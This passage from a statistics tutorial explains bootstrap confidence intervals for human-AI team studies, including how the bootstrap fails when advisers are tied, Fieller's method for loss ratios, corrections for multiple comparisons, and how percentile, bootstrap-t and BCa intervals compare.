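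Picking the better adviser from a study's own data inflates R∅, which makes B − R∅ too small, so the study slightly underestimates complementarity. Many experimenters choose an AI about as accurate as their participants, as Bansal and colleagues did, because a team has the most to gain when the two are similarly accurate, but this choice unintentionally makes the bias larger.

### Why the bootstrap fails at a tie

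Andrews (1997), in *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap*, studied an average that is known not to be negative. The natural estimate is the observed average, or zero if the observed average is negative. Andrews proved that when the true average is exactly zero, the bootstrap does not reproduce the estimate's sampling distribution, even in very large samples. *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary* (2000) is the usual reference for the result. It applies directly to R∅, because

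max(H, A) = A + max(0, H − A)

and H − A has a true value of zero when the advisers are tied.

The bootstrap goes wrong because it treats the observed data as the truth. Two equally good advisers almost never have equal averages in a sample. If one is ahead by, say, 1.2 standard errors, the bootstrap simulates a world in which that adviser really is better by 1.2 standard errors. More data doesn't help, because the observed gap and the standard error shrink at the same rate. The gap stays around one standard error, and the shape of the bootstrap distribution still depends on chance. If one adviser is truly better, the gap grows to many standard errors as the study gets larger, and the problem disappears.

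*Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (2014) generalises the result. When the underlying averages are approximately normal, the bootstrap works for a function of them only if the function is differentiable at their true values. The maximum of two numbers is differentiable except where they are equal.

An inconsistent bootstrap can produce intervals that cover the true value more often than intended, as Andrews found for two kinds of percentile interval. In the running example, suppose the AI earns exactly 35 cents on fixed profiles and the participants' true average is also 35. Because R∅ can't fall below 35 in any resample, the interval misses the true value only when the participants do so well that the interval's lower end rises above 35. This happens in 2.5% of studies, so a "95%" interval has 97.5% coverage.

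The result is less benign for the team's lead over the better adviser. A resampled lead is positive only if the team beats both advisers in that resample. If the team, the human and the AI all have the same true payoff, and the team's two leads vary independently, the percentile interval will lie entirely above zero in about 0.03% of studies and entirely below zero in about 12%, when each figure should be 2.5%. An analyst would very rarely make a false claim of complementarity, but would too often conclude that the team is worse than the better adviser.

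Subtracting the bootstrap's estimate of bias removes only about 40% of the error in R∅ at a tie. Hirano and Porter (2012) proved in *Impossibility results for nondifferentiable functionals* that when a quantity isn't differentiable in the underlying distribution, no estimator of it can be even approximately unbiased both at the point where differentiability fails and close to it. So any correction that is exactly right for tied advisers will be wrong for advisers who are nearly tied, and researchers can't tell from the data which case they have.

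### Avoiding the maximum

For most studies, it is best to avoid estimating R∅. A team beats the better of two advisers if and only if it beats both, so the analyst can test the team against the human and the AI separately, and claim complementarity only if the team is significantly better in both tests. This requires no correction for running two tests. If the claim is false, at least one adviser is at least as good as the team, and the test against that adviser has at most a 5% chance of a false positive.

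The same reasoning gives a confidence limit. Compute one-sided 95% lower limits for the team's lead over the human and its lead over the AI, and the lower of the two is a valid 95% lower limit for its lead over whichever is better. An upper limit needs more care, because both upper limits have to be right when the human and the AI are tied. In the running example, the team leads the participants by 6 cents and the AI by 1, so the lead over the AI determines the result. With fixed profiles, the one-sided lower limit for that lead is almost exactly zero, while the two-sided interval of −0.2 to 2.2 cents includes zero. The evidence that the team beats the AI is weak, because the result changes with the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test.

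Requiring both tests reduces power somewhat. If the team's true lead over each adviser is 2.5 standard errors, each one-sided test succeeds about 80% of the time, but both succeed only 65% of the time if the tests are independent. The loss is largest when the advisers are tied and disappears when one is clearly worse.

An analyst who needs an interval for R∅ itself, rather than an assessment of the team, can use the m-out-of-n bootstrap. Each resample contains fewer participants (m) than the study (n), so it is noisier and the observed gap between the advisers is smaller relative to the noise. With 50 participants drawn from 200, the standard error doubles, so a gap of 1.2 standard errors shrinks to 0.6. In theory, the method works when the advisers are tied if m grows with n while m/n approaches zero. Before building the interval, the analyst multiplies the difference between each resampled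 R∅ and the observed one by √(m/n), the same correction as in section 2.

Choosing m is difficult. If m is too small, an adviser who leads by three standard errors will seem to lead by only 1.5, and the interval will include a tie that the data practically rule out. If m is too large, the original problem returns. The method also needs many units. For example, five profiles drawn from 20 are too few to give a reliable interval.

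A third approach, from *Inference on Winners* (Isaiah Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024), provides estimates and intervals for the true value of an option that was selected because it looked best in the data. (The counterexample above is by Donald Andrews.) One version of the intervals is valid among the studies in which that option won, but it can become extremely wide when the top options had similar estimates. A hybrid version limits the width. These are the right intervals for a hospital about to adopt an AI because it outscored the doctors in a trial, since the hospital wants to know how good that AI is. They don't quite answer the question about R∅, because if the AI won by luck, its true payoff is lower than R∅, and a team could beat the AI without beating the doctors.

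### An experiment with close advisers

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a classroom experiment in which 69 participants decided how much stock to order over a series of periods. Each participant played up to three games, based on real sales data for three products, with a different form of assistance in each. In one, a conventional algorithm recommended an order and the participant decided. In another, the participant also saw a language model's recommendation and its reasoning. In the third, the language model decided and the participant could give it guidance every four periods. The paper counts the first arrangement as the human alone and the second as the team. It counts the language model with the algorithm but no human as the AI alone.

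| Who decided | Average normalised profit | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human with the algorithm ("human alone") | 0.466 | ±0.025 |
| Language model with the algorithm ("AI alone") | 0.482 | ±0.007 |
| Human with both ("team") | 0.534 | ±0.020 |

The team's lead over the better of the other two was 0.0496, about 10%. Baek and colleagues bootstrapped the participants 10,000 times and obtained a one-sided p-value of 0.0001, which is one resample in 10,000.

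The human and the AI are only about 1.2 standard errors apart, close enough to make the ordinary bootstrap unreliable. The benchmark also involves three choices instead of one, because Baek and colleagues compared the human and the AI separately for each product. The average of the three winners is 0.4842, slightly higher than the AI's overall 0.482. But the team's lead is too large for these issues to matter. Each product's human average has a standard error of roughly 0.022, so even if the human and the AI were tied on all three products, the benchmark would be too high by only about 0.009, and correcting that would increase the lead.

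The separate tests confirm the result without using a maximum. The team outperformed both the human alone (p = 0.00025) and the AI alone (p = 0.000009), and even the larger p-value is very strong evidence.

In their bootstrap, Baek and colleagues treated the AI's payoff as a known number, although they had estimated it from 100 runs per product. The margins in the table suggest that including the uncertainty in that estimate would widen the interval for the team's lead over the AI by about 6%. The bootstrap also resampled participants separately for each combination of product and assistance, about 21 people at a time, although the same person played under several arrangements. If people who do well in one game tend to do well in another, this overstates the uncertainty in the team's lead over the human.

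A stricter comparison gives a much weaker result. Baek and colleagues note that a team can beat both averages without anyone benefiting from the collaboration, if weak players copy the AI and strong players ignore it. They also compared the team with a benchmark that takes the better of the human and the AI for each person before averaging. The team's margins over this benchmark were 0.048, −0.012 and 0.022 for the three products, and only the first interval excluded zero. The margins average about 0.019, and combining the three published intervals gives a range of roughly −0.005 to 0.044.

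Moving the maximum inside the average raises the benchmark, just as going from R∅ to R does, and brings back some of the same overfitting. Each person played only one game per arrangement, so a player who got lucky when playing alone counts as someone who could beat the AI. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the team, and the true individual benefit probably lies between the two results.

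Baek and colleagues also estimate the smallest share of people who must have gained from the collaboration, and report at least 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9% for the three products. They get each figure by finding the profit level where the share of people at or below it differs most between the benchmark and the team. This is another maximum chosen from the data. It can hardly ever be zero in a resample, so bootstrap intervals that exclude zero, as all three do, are little evidence of a gain. Even if two groups of 21 people had identical abilities, the largest gap between them would average up to about 19 percentage points by chance. The first product's figure is far above that level, but the other two are much less secure.

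All of these intervals keep the three products fixed. An interval for new products, calculated from the three individual-level leads alone, would run from about −0.06 to 0.09 because those leads differ so much.

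## Comparing conditions and expressing losses as shares

Most studies of AI assistance conclude with a comparison, such as that people did better with the AI than without it, that one style of explanation beat another, or that the team beat the AI. These claims are about differences, so the interval has to be for the difference. The analyst subtracts one payoff from the other in each resample and builds the interval from the resulting differences. Many papers instead report one interval per condition and leave readers to check whether the intervals overlap.

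### Why overlap is a poor test

Suppose two independent estimates each have a 95% interval that extends h on either side. The intervals separate only if the estimates differ by more than 2h. But independent errors partly cancel, so the 95% interval for the difference extends only √2 × h, or about 1.41h, on either side. A difference between 1.41h and 2h is therefore significant at the 5% level even though the intervals overlap.

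*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* (2016) describes informal polls in which a large majority of scientists shown pairs of bars like these wrongly called them equivalent. In a simulation in *Contrasting Diversity Values* (2013), 95% intervals for samples from populations with the same mean overlapped 99.5% of the time. A reader who accepts a difference only when the intervals don't overlap is therefore testing at roughly the 0.5% level and will miss many real differences. Using 84% intervals came closest to a 5% test, but this method requires independent estimates with similar standard errors.

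Comparing each condition with the AI causes the opposite mistake. Suppose that in the running example the 100 people who saw the first explanation style averaged 37 cents and the other 100 averaged 35. With the profiles fixed, each average has a standard error of 0.85 cents. The first group's lead over the AI is 2 cents (0.3 to 3.7) and the second group's is zero (−1.7 to 1.7). The difference between the styles is also 2 cents, but its interval is −0.4 to 4.4, so the study hasn't shown that they differ, and it would be a mistake to conclude that only the first style works.

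### Which draws to share

What the two sides of a comparison have in common in the study, they should also have in common in each resample.

**The same people in both conditions.** All 200 participants judged the profiles alone and then with the AI. The analyst draws each participant once and keeps both sets of answers. With new profiles as well as new people, and the same variance shares as in section 4, the separate intervals are about 25.7 to 34.3 cents alone and 32.0 to 40.0 with the AI. They overlap. If the two averages were independent, the interval for the 6-cent gain would be 0.1 to 11.9 cents. If they have a correlation of 0.6, because the same people and profiles produce both, it is 2.3 to 9.7. (The gain includes any benefit from simply looking at a profile twice, which no resampling scheme can remove.)

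The two explanation styles were shown to different people who judged the same profiles, so the analyst draws participants separately within each group but draws one set of profiles and applies it to both. A hard set of profiles then lowers both averages, and most of the effect cancels in the difference between them. Drawing a separate set for each group would widen the interval from about ±2.4 cents to ±5.9 cents. Separate draws would be correct if the groups had judged unrelated sets of profiles.

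To compare a team and an AI on the same items, the analyst draws the profiles once and looks up both payoffs for each profile.

Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of draw in *Beyond Detection*. They tested whether five language models could protect a user from rental scams, using 300 scripted conversations in 20 families of 15 related cases. Each model saw every conversation twice, once turn by turn and once as a finished transcript. To compare results on the same conversations, they drew whole families and kept both results for each conversation. To compare the rental scams with a separate set of job scams, they drew the two sets of families independently.

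Some of the models are old, but their intervals illustrate the method well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, correctly identified what was wrong in 11.7% of scams turn by turn (interval 6.7 to 16.7) and in 4.2% from the transcript (0.8 to 8.8). These intervals overlap, but the paired difference is 7.5 points, and its interval of 1.7 to 13.3 excludes zero.

Pairing can narrow or widen the interval. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the paired interval is about ±6.3 points, compared with ±9.1 if the two results are treated as independent. For GPT-4.1-mini, the paired interval is wider, at ±8.1 compared with ±7.1, which suggests that the model did worse from a transcript on the families it handled better turn by turn. Assuming independence as a precaution would have made that interval too narrow.

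### The team's lead over the AI

Section 4 left this calculation open. Suppose the team is right 85% of the time on the 14 profiles that the AI gets right, and 41.7% of the time on the other six. This gives the familiar 72% overall. (It also puts about 20% of the variance between profiles, slightly more than the 15% assumed earlier.)

On a profile that the AI gets right, the team earns 42.5 cents and the AI 50, so the team's lead is −7.5 cents. On one that the AI gets wrong, the lead is 20.8 cents. The average is

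(14 × −7.5 + 6 × 20.8)/20 ≈ 1 cent

The standard deviation of these 20 leads is 13.0 cents. Dividing by √20 gives a standard error of 2.9 cents, so when the analyst resamples profiles, the interval extends 5.7 cents either side of the mean, from −4.7 to 6.7. If the analyst had drawn separate profiles for the team and the AI, the interval would have extended 10.9 cents either side.

All of this uncertainty comes from how many of the drawn profiles the AI gets right. Each additional correct answer lowers the team's lead by 1.4 cents. The team is ahead by 1 cent when the AI gets 14 right and behind by 0.4 cents when it gets 15 right. The AI gets 15 or more right in about 42% of resamples.

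If the analyst instead draws 14 profiles from those the AI got right and six from those it got wrong, the AI's accuracy stays at 70%. If every profile within a group is equally hard for the team, the lead is exactly 1 cent in every draw of profiles, and the only uncertainty comes from the participants. The table adds the participants' share of the uncertainty. Real profiles would vary more within each group, so the last column assumes that the team's accuracy varies there with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

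| What a repeat of the study would change | Lead if profiles in a group are equally hard (cents) | Lead if they vary (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| People only | −0.2 to 2.2 | −0.2 to 2.2 |
| People and profiles, with the AI right on 14 of 20 | −0.2 to 2.2 | −1.5 to 3.5 |
| People and profiles, with the AI's accuracy free to vary | −4.8 to 6.8 | −5.2 to 7.2 |

The first row is about these 20 defendants. The second is about whether the team would beat an AI known to be 70% accurate, and the third is about whether it would beat *this* AI, whose accuracy is estimated from only 20 profiles. All three intervals include zero. A court deciding whether to keep people involved needs an answer to the third question, and running the AI on many more profiles, as section 4 proposes, would provide one. Under these assumptions, the team's lead shrinks by 0.28 cents for each percentage point of AI accuracy and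 reaches zero at 73.5%. A run of 2,000 profiles would estimate the AI's accuracy to within about 2 points, which adds so little uncertainty that the interval would be nearly as narrow as in the second row.

### Dividing a loss by Δ

Reliance loss and discrimination loss, the two ways of falling short of the ideal decision-maker, are both expressed as shares of Δ. In their 2024 framework, Guo and colleagues also suggest dividing the difference between two conditions by Δ to show how much of the possible gain one explanation adds over another. Dividing by Δ puts studies with different payoffs on one scale, but the result then depends on a denominator that may be close to zero.

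The hotel-review experiment shows the danger of dividing by a small Δ. R barely exceeded R∅, and the assisted participants earned less than R∅. If, for illustration, they fell 10 percentage points of accuracy short of R, their total loss would be five times a Δ of 2 points, ten times a Δ of 1 point, and twenty times a Δ of half a point, even though their decisions would be the same in each case. The published Δ also comes from the overfitted R, so the true Δ was probably even smaller.

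The same data give a very different share under another baseline. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues take R∅ to be the best guess without seeing the review or the AI's answer, which makes Δ about 50 points. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points (7 to 13), which is a fifth of this Δ but would be several times the earlier paper's Δ. The paper sensibly reports the 10 points directly, since they are easier to interpret than either share.

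An analyst doesn't need the ratio to show that one explanation is better than another, because dividing by a positive Δ doesn't change which condition does better. The analyst can test the difference in cents, then report the share to indicate its size. Where the design allows, the analysis should also use a single Δ for all conditions. In the running example, participants gave their first answers before seeing any explanation, so the true Δ is the same for both styles, and any difference between the two estimates of Δ is noise.

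### A Δ that cannot be negative

An ideal decision-maker fitted and scored on the same rows never does worse than one fixed policy, so the estimated Δ is zero or more in every resample, even if the true Δ is zero. The output doesn't show that Δ may be meaningless as a denominator.

In section 5's example of overfitting, the estimates of R and Δ were 44 and 9 cents. The total loss is then estimated at (44 − 36)/9, or 89% of Δ, with a narrow interval, even though the true share is undefined because the true Δ was zero.

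Overfitting also pulls the share towards 1, because it adds the same amount to the top and bottom of the fraction. If R were truly 38 cents, the loss would be 67%, but the overfitted estimate would still be 89%. When a team does worse than R∅, as in the hotel-review data, the true share is above 1 and overfitting makes it look smaller. If Δ is scored on held-out items, some resampled values can fall below zero, and if many do, the ratio is unsafe to use.

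### Percentile intervals and Fieller's method

The obvious interval for a ratio takes the middle 95% of the resampled ratios. In the 1930s and 1940s Edgar Fieller developed an alternative that avoids dividing. Write L for the loss in cents, here R − B, and r for a possible value of the true ratio. If r is correct, then L − rΔ is zero on average. Fieller's method keeps every r for which the observed L − rΔ is within q standard errors of zero:

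(L − rΔ)² ≤ q²(s₁² − 2rc + r²s₂²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of L and Δ, c is the covariance of L and Δ, and q is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The analyst can estimate s₁, s₂ and c from the same bootstrap resamples. The covariance matters because L and Δ both contain R.

Solving the inequality for r gives an ordinary interval if Δ is significantly different from zero. Otherwise, it gives either every number outside a middle range or all real numbers.

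*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) shows why Fieller's confidence set for L/Δ can be unbounded. With Δ on the horizontal axis and L on the vertical axis, the estimated ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the estimate. An ellipse around the estimate represents its uncertainty, and Fieller's set contains the slopes of all lines through the origin that touch the ellipse. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, one of those lines is vertical, so the slopes have no limit. If the ellipse contains the origin, every line through the origin touches it, so the set includes every possible ratio.

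The table compares the two methods for four invented studies. The standard error is 0.6 cents for L and 0.5 cents for Δ, and for simplicity their errors are normal and uncorrelated. In the first row, R is 38 cents, as in the running example. The second and third rows resemble the hotel-review data in that the team earns less than R∅.

| L (cents) | Δ (cents) | L/Δ | Percentile interval | Fieller's set |
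|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.27 to 1.23 | 0.27 to 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.67 | 0.5 to 7.4 | 0.6 to 9.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | −14 to 21 | below −10.7 or above 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | −14 to 15 | every number |

The methods agree in the first row because they solve the same equation. When every resampled Δ is positive, a resampled ratio is below r exactly when L − rΔ is negative. The percentile interval in the third row is badly wrong because it includes a loss of zero, which the data rule out, and omits very large losses that are consistent with the data. Since the true Δ can't be negative, an analyst can discard the negative part of Fieller's set and report that the loss is at least 0.76 of Δ, with no upper limit.

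No method can safely avoid intervals with no upper limit. Von Luxburg and Franz cite proofs that any method which always gives finite limits for a ratio can have coverage arbitrarily far below its nominal level. When Δ is close to zero, the data can't distinguish a true value of 0.01 cents from one of 0.0001 cents, and the ratio differs a hundredfold between them.

Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, tested several methods in simulations. Standard bootstrap intervals worked when the denominator was clearly different from zero, and failed otherwise. He generally advises using them only if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its mean. Only the first row of the table meets this condition. He also reanalysed, without the bootstrap, a published dataset in which the denominator was barely significant. Fieller's method put the upper limit for one ratio at 498, while every other method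 he tried put it below 10.

He also warns against two shortcuts. The first divides the ends of the interval for L by the observed Δ, as if Δ were known exactly, which would give 1.0 to 4.0 in the third row. The second computes a ratio for each participant and averages the ratios. Some participants will have a Δ close to zero, and their ratios will dominate the average. In the simulations, this method became less reliable with larger samples because the interval narrowed around a biased value. The analyst should average L and Δ over participants first and then divide once.

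In 1995, Hwang proposed a bootstrap version of Fieller's method that resamples the standardised value of L − rΔ instead of the ratio and then solves the same inequality. It can also give unbounded sets. Von Luxburg and Franz found that Hwang's intervals tended to be slightly too narrow and Fieller's slightly too wide, and they recommend Fieller's method unless the data have very heavy tails. Payoffs between 0 and 50 cents don't have heavy tails, but a study with few profiles should still replace 1.96 with the larger value from a t-distribution.

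Whichever method analysts use, they should report the raw loss alongside the share. In the first three rows of the table, L is 2 cents with an interval of 0.8 to 3.2, and a small Δ does not affect that result. In health economics, where researchers divide a treatment's extra cost by its extra benefit, *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* (2026) recommends showing the joint distribution of the two. The equivalent here is a scatter plot of L against Δ across the resamples, which shows how close the denominator comes to zero.

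### Resamples with a zero denominator

Software returns an error or infinity when Δ is exactly zero, and analysts usually drop those resamples. The resulting interval describes only the repeats of the study in which the ratio could be calculated. In the six-trial example from section 2, Δ is zero in about 44% of all possible resamples. Choosing case by case gained nothing in these resamples, so dropping them raises the average Δ by nearly 80%. Every resample in which Δ is tiny but not zero is still included.

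Dropping a few resamples is harmless when the denominator is a count that rarely reaches zero. Xu and colleagues measured how often a model identified the right problem among the cases in which it intervened, and computed intervals from the resamples with at least one intervention. Llama 3.1 8B intervened in 58 of 240 scams, so its denominator should seldom be zero. But if a model had intervened in only one of the 20 families, 36% of resamples would leave that family out and have a denominator of zero. One model never intervened, and Xu and colleagues rightly call its rate undefined. Papers should state how many resamples they dropped. If they dropped more than a handful, they should use Fieller's method for the ratio or report the raw difference instead.

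Reporting a ratio only when Fieller's set is bounded creates the same selection across studies. Franz points out that the reported intervals can then have arbitrarily low coverage.

### Several explanations at once

Comparing more conditions raises the chance of a false finding. If no explanation has any effect and an analyst forms 11 independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one excludes zero is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%.

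*Explanations are a Means to an End* reports 11 such intervals, three for hotel reviews and eight for book and beer reviews, all at the 95% level. A Bonferroni correction for 11 comparisons raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.84, which makes every interval 45% wider. The intervals for all three gains on hotel reviews still exclude zero. Among the other eight, the clearest result is a loss of 2 points on beer reviews when people saw explanations for both possible answers. Its interval widens from between −3 and −1 to about −3.4 to −0.6, but the published limits are rounded to whole points, so it is hard to tell whether the exact interval would also exclude zero.

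The most interesting comparison, between real heatmaps and ones that highlighted random words, is not among the 11. On the hotel reviews, the real heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 points and the random ones raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The 3-point difference estimates how much the content of the explanation helped. If the groups were of similar size, the interval for that difference extends about 3 points on either side, so it may or may not include zero.

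Bonferroni treats the comparisons as unrelated, but comparisons with the same control group tend to err together. Simultaneous intervals take advantage of this. They aim to contain *all* the true differences at once in 95% of studies. To build them, the analyst:

1. computes every difference in each resample, using one shared draw of profiles;
2. subtracts the observed difference, divides by that difference's standard error and ignores the sign;
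3. keeps only the largest of these values from each resample;
4. finds the 95th percentile of the largest values, and uses it in place of 1.96 for every interval.

For four explanation styles and a control group of equal size, this multiplier is about 2.44, compared with 2.50 for Bonferroni. The difference grows as the comparisons become more strongly correlated. The method also needs fewer resamples than Bonferroni. With 11 comparisons and 1,000 resamples, each end of a Bonferroni percentile interval depends on the two or three most extreme resamples, so Bonferroni needs at least 10,000 resamples.

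The correction applies when any one of several results would count as a success, as with the claim that at least one explanation helped. It isn't needed for section 5's two tests of complementarity.

Adding conditions widens the intervals more by shrinking the groups than by requiring a correction for multiple comparisons. With the 200 participants of the running example in two groups, the interval for the difference extends 2.4 cents on either side of the estimate. With five groups of 40, the interval for each comparison with the control group extends 3.7 cents, or 4.6 with the simultaneous multiplier. An explanation would then have to raise accuracy by about 9 percentage points to be distinguishable from the control, which is more than any explanation achieved in the book and beer reviews. A study of this size can properly test one explanation against one control, and researchers should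 name that comparison before collecting the data.

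## Turning resampled payoffs into an interval

Most of the bootstrap intervals so far have been percentile intervals, which take the middle 95% of the resampled values. This is the simplest of several ways to turn the same resamples into a range. For B in the running example, with 200 participants and fixed profiles, changing the method would move the ends of the interval by only a few hundredths of a cent. With 20 sampled profiles, or a scoring rule that includes a rare and costly mistake, the ends can differ by several cents between methods.

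### Four formulas

Write θ̂ for the estimate from the observed data, θ* for its value in one resample, and q(α) for the α quantile of the resampled values, so that q(0.025) is the 2.5th percentile. The percentile interval is

q(0.025) to q(0.975)

The basic interval, which Hesterberg calls the reverse percentile interval, is the mirror image of this range around the estimate:

2θ̂ − q(0.975) to 2θ̂ − q(0.025)

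The basic interval assumes that θ̂ differs from the true value in the same way that θ* differs from θ̂. This helps when an estimate has a simple bias. In section 5's example with 20 trials per cluster, where the true R was 35 cents, the percentile interval would be centred near 37.1 cents and the basic interval near 35.1.

The bootstrap-t interval uses the standard error of each resample, se*, to compute

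t* = (θ* − θ̂)/se*

The quantiles of t* then replace the usual values from a t-distribution table:

θ̂ − t*(0.975) × se to θ̂ − t*(0.025) × se

A formula gives se* for an average, but R has no such formula, so the analyst would have to bootstrap every resample again to estimate se*. With 1,000 resamples and 100 second-level resamples of each, the analyst would compute R about 100,000 times.

Efron introduced the BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) interval in 1987. It also reads its ends from the sorted resampled values, but replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with

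Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

where z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper. Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The bias correction z₀ is zero if half the resampled values fall below the estimate. The acceleration a measures how fast the standard error changes as the true value changes. Analysts usually estimate it by leaving out one unit at a time, and for an average it equals the skewness of the units divided by 6√n. With grouped data, the analyst has to leave out a whole participant or profile, not a single trial. If z₀ and a are both zero, BCa gives the percentile interval.

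### The team's lead, recalculated

In section 6, the team led the AI by 1 cent on average. It trailed by 7.5 cents on each of 14 profiles and led by 20.8 cents on each of the other six. If the analyst resamples only the profiles, the lead in each resample depends only on how many draws come from those six, so the analyst can get every interval exactly from a binomial table.

| Method | 95% interval for the lead (cents) |
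|---|---|
| Ordinary t interval | −5.2 to 7.2 |
| Percentile | −4.7 to 6.7 |
| Basic | −4.7 to 6.7 |
| Bootstrap-t | −4.2 to 9.7 |
| BCa | −3.3 to 8.1 |

The percentile interval is 9% shorter than the t interval. Part of the gap comes from the small-sample shortfall described in section 1, which is a factor of 0.975 for 20 units. The rest comes from the percentile interval extending about 1.96 standard errors each way, while the t interval extends 2.09, a further factor of 0.936. Hesterberg calculates that, for 20 units with a normal distribution, the percentile interval misses the true value 3.6% of the time on each side instead of 2.5%. His "expanded" percentile interval corrects for this by using more extreme percentiles, which are the 1.6th and 98.4th for 20 units.

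The team gains a lot on a few profiles, which skews the leads to the right, so the bootstrap-t and BCa intervals extend further upwards. The percentile and basic intervals coincide only because the resampled lead can take just 21 values; they usually differ when data are skewed. For 23 telephone repair times with an average of 16.5 and a long right tail, Hesterberg's percentile interval runs from 10.1 to 25.4 and his basic interval from 7.6 to 22.9. A correct interval should extend further towards the long tail, but the basic interval extends further away from it. Peter Hall's 1992 book on the bootstrap calls the percentile interval "the wrong pivot, backwards". Hesterberg adds that the basic interval is the same wrong pivot forwards, and advises against using it.

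The BCa interval depends on how the software counts ties. About 19% of resamples have a lead of exactly 1 cent, the same as the estimate. The calculation in the table counts half of these ties as below the estimate, the convention that Owen (2025) adopts in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*. The standard formula for z₀ counts only values strictly below the estimate, which would change the interval to −4.7 to 5.3 and put the longer side below the estimate. Resampling participants as well as profiles eliminates most of the ties.

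### How quickly the errors shrink

Statisticians compare these methods by how fast the coverage error falls as the sample grows. For a one-sided limit, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for the t, percentile and basic intervals, and in proportion to 1/n for bootstrap-t and BCa. Quadrupling the sample therefore halves the error for the first group and quarters it for the second. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, credit Hall in 1988 with the first proof of the 1/n rate for BCa.

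For two-sided intervals, the errors at the two ends largely cancel, and all five methods have a total error of order 1/n. But a claim such as "the team beats the AI" depends only on the lower limit, so an error there is not offset by an opposite error at the upper limit.

In all these results, n is the number of *independent units*. If the claim is about new profiles, the running example has an n of 20, not 4,000. Using 4,000 would understate the 1/√n errors by a factor of 14 and the 1/n errors by a factor of 200. The theorems also assume that the estimate changes smoothly with the data, so none of these formulas fixes the failure at a tie described in section 5.

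Hall also derived approximate coverage errors for averages, based on the skewness γ and excess kurtosis κ of the data. Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals*, added the missing entry for the t interval, whose coverage differs from 95% by about

(0.117/n) × (0.14κ − 2.12γ²)

The table gives these approximations for 20 units. The skewed data follow an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2. The last column, from Hesterberg's simulations, shows how many exponential units each method needs before its miss rate on each side is within a tenth of the intended 2.5%.

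| Method | Coverage, normal data | Coverage, skewed data | Skewed units needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t | 95.0% | 90.5% | 4,815 |
| Percentile | 93.0% | 89.7% | 2,383 |
| Basic | 93.0% | – | over 8,000 |
| Bootstrap-t | 95.0% | 95.0% | 101 |
| BCa | 93.0% | 91.1% | – |

Thirty observations, the usual rule of thumb, are far too few for skewed data. On exponential data, the t interval was more accurate than the percentile bootstrap interval for samples of up to 34, and less accurate for larger ones. People tend to use the percentile bootstrap for small samples and the t interval for large ones, which Hesterberg calls backward.

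BCa does worse in small samples than its theoretical error rate suggests. With ten exponential observations, Owen's simulated coverage was 94.2% for bootstrap-t, 90.0% for the t interval and 87.7% for BCa, and he rules out BCa for averages of small samples. A BCa interval for an average always lies between the smallest and largest observations. Bootstrap-t achieved its higher coverage with intervals that were on average 40% longer than the t intervals.

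BCa has done better on other statistics. DiCiccio and Efron computed 90% intervals for the correlation between two blood counts in 20 HIV patients. If the data are normal, the exact interval is 0.47 to 0.86. BCa matched it to two decimal places when the resamples came from a fitted normal distribution, while the standard interval was 0.55 to 0.90. When they resampled the patients instead, BCa gave 0.55 to 0.85. They acknowledge that BCa's advantage in small samples is often less striking without a parametric model.

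The ordinary t interval sometimes works better than bootstrap-t for averages. Owen describes a study of 2,400 numerical integration tasks in which the percentile interval failed to reach acceptable coverage 1,698 times, bootstrap-t 81 times and the ordinary t interval three times. The estimates were nearly symmetric with heavy tails, which suits the t interval. For payoffs, a reasonable rule is to use the t interval when the units' averages look roughly symmetric and bootstrap-t when they are clearly skewed.

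### Losses too rare to appear

Suppose the scoring rule adds a $20 penalty for a mistake that occurs in 1 trial in 1,000. The penalty costs 2 cents per trial on average, twice the team's lead over the AI. A study with 2,000 unrelated trials has a 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 13.5%, chance of containing no such mistake. Resamples contain only observed trials, so in that case none includes the penalty, and every formula above gives an interval for a payoff that excludes it.

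Grouping makes this worse. If only 1 profile in 50 can lead to the mistake, and 1 person in 20 then makes it, the overall rate is still 1 in 1,000. But a study with 20 profiles has a 67% chance of including no such profile, however many people take part.

If the mistake does occur, the interval still depends on very few observations. Suppose it happens twice in 2,000 independent trials. Each occurrence adds 1 cent to the average cost per trial, so the estimated cost is 2 cents per trial.

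| Method | 95% interval for the cost (cents per trial) |
|---|---|
| Percentile | 0 to 5 |
| Basic | −1 to 4 |
| Bootstrap-t | 0.1 to infinity |
| BCa (counting half of ties) | 0 to 7 |
| Exact binomial | 0.2 to 7.2 |

The basic interval includes negative costs, which are impossible. The bootstrap-t interval has no upper limit because 13.5% of resamples contain no penalty, which makes their standard error zero and t* infinite. In Owen's simulations of counts with an average of 1, some bootstrap-t intervals were also infinite, even with 19 observations. To fix this, he replaces the bootstrap's whole-number resampling counts with random weights from a beta distribution, which are never exactly zero, so the interval is always finite. With ten exponential observations, this interval covered the true average 93.1% of the time and was 19% shorter than the ordinary bootstrap-t interval.

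For a simple rate like this one, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval is the best choice. It works even when no penalties occur in the study. If the true rate were 0.15%, 2,000 independent trials would have only a 5% chance of containing no penalties. The 95% upper limit is therefore 0.15%, which means the penalty could cost up to 3 cents per trial on average. The analyst can report this limit next to a bootstrap interval for the ordinary payoffs. A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely beforehand, gives almost the same limit. A prior based on court records could give a tighter limit, but the result would depend on how well those records match the study.

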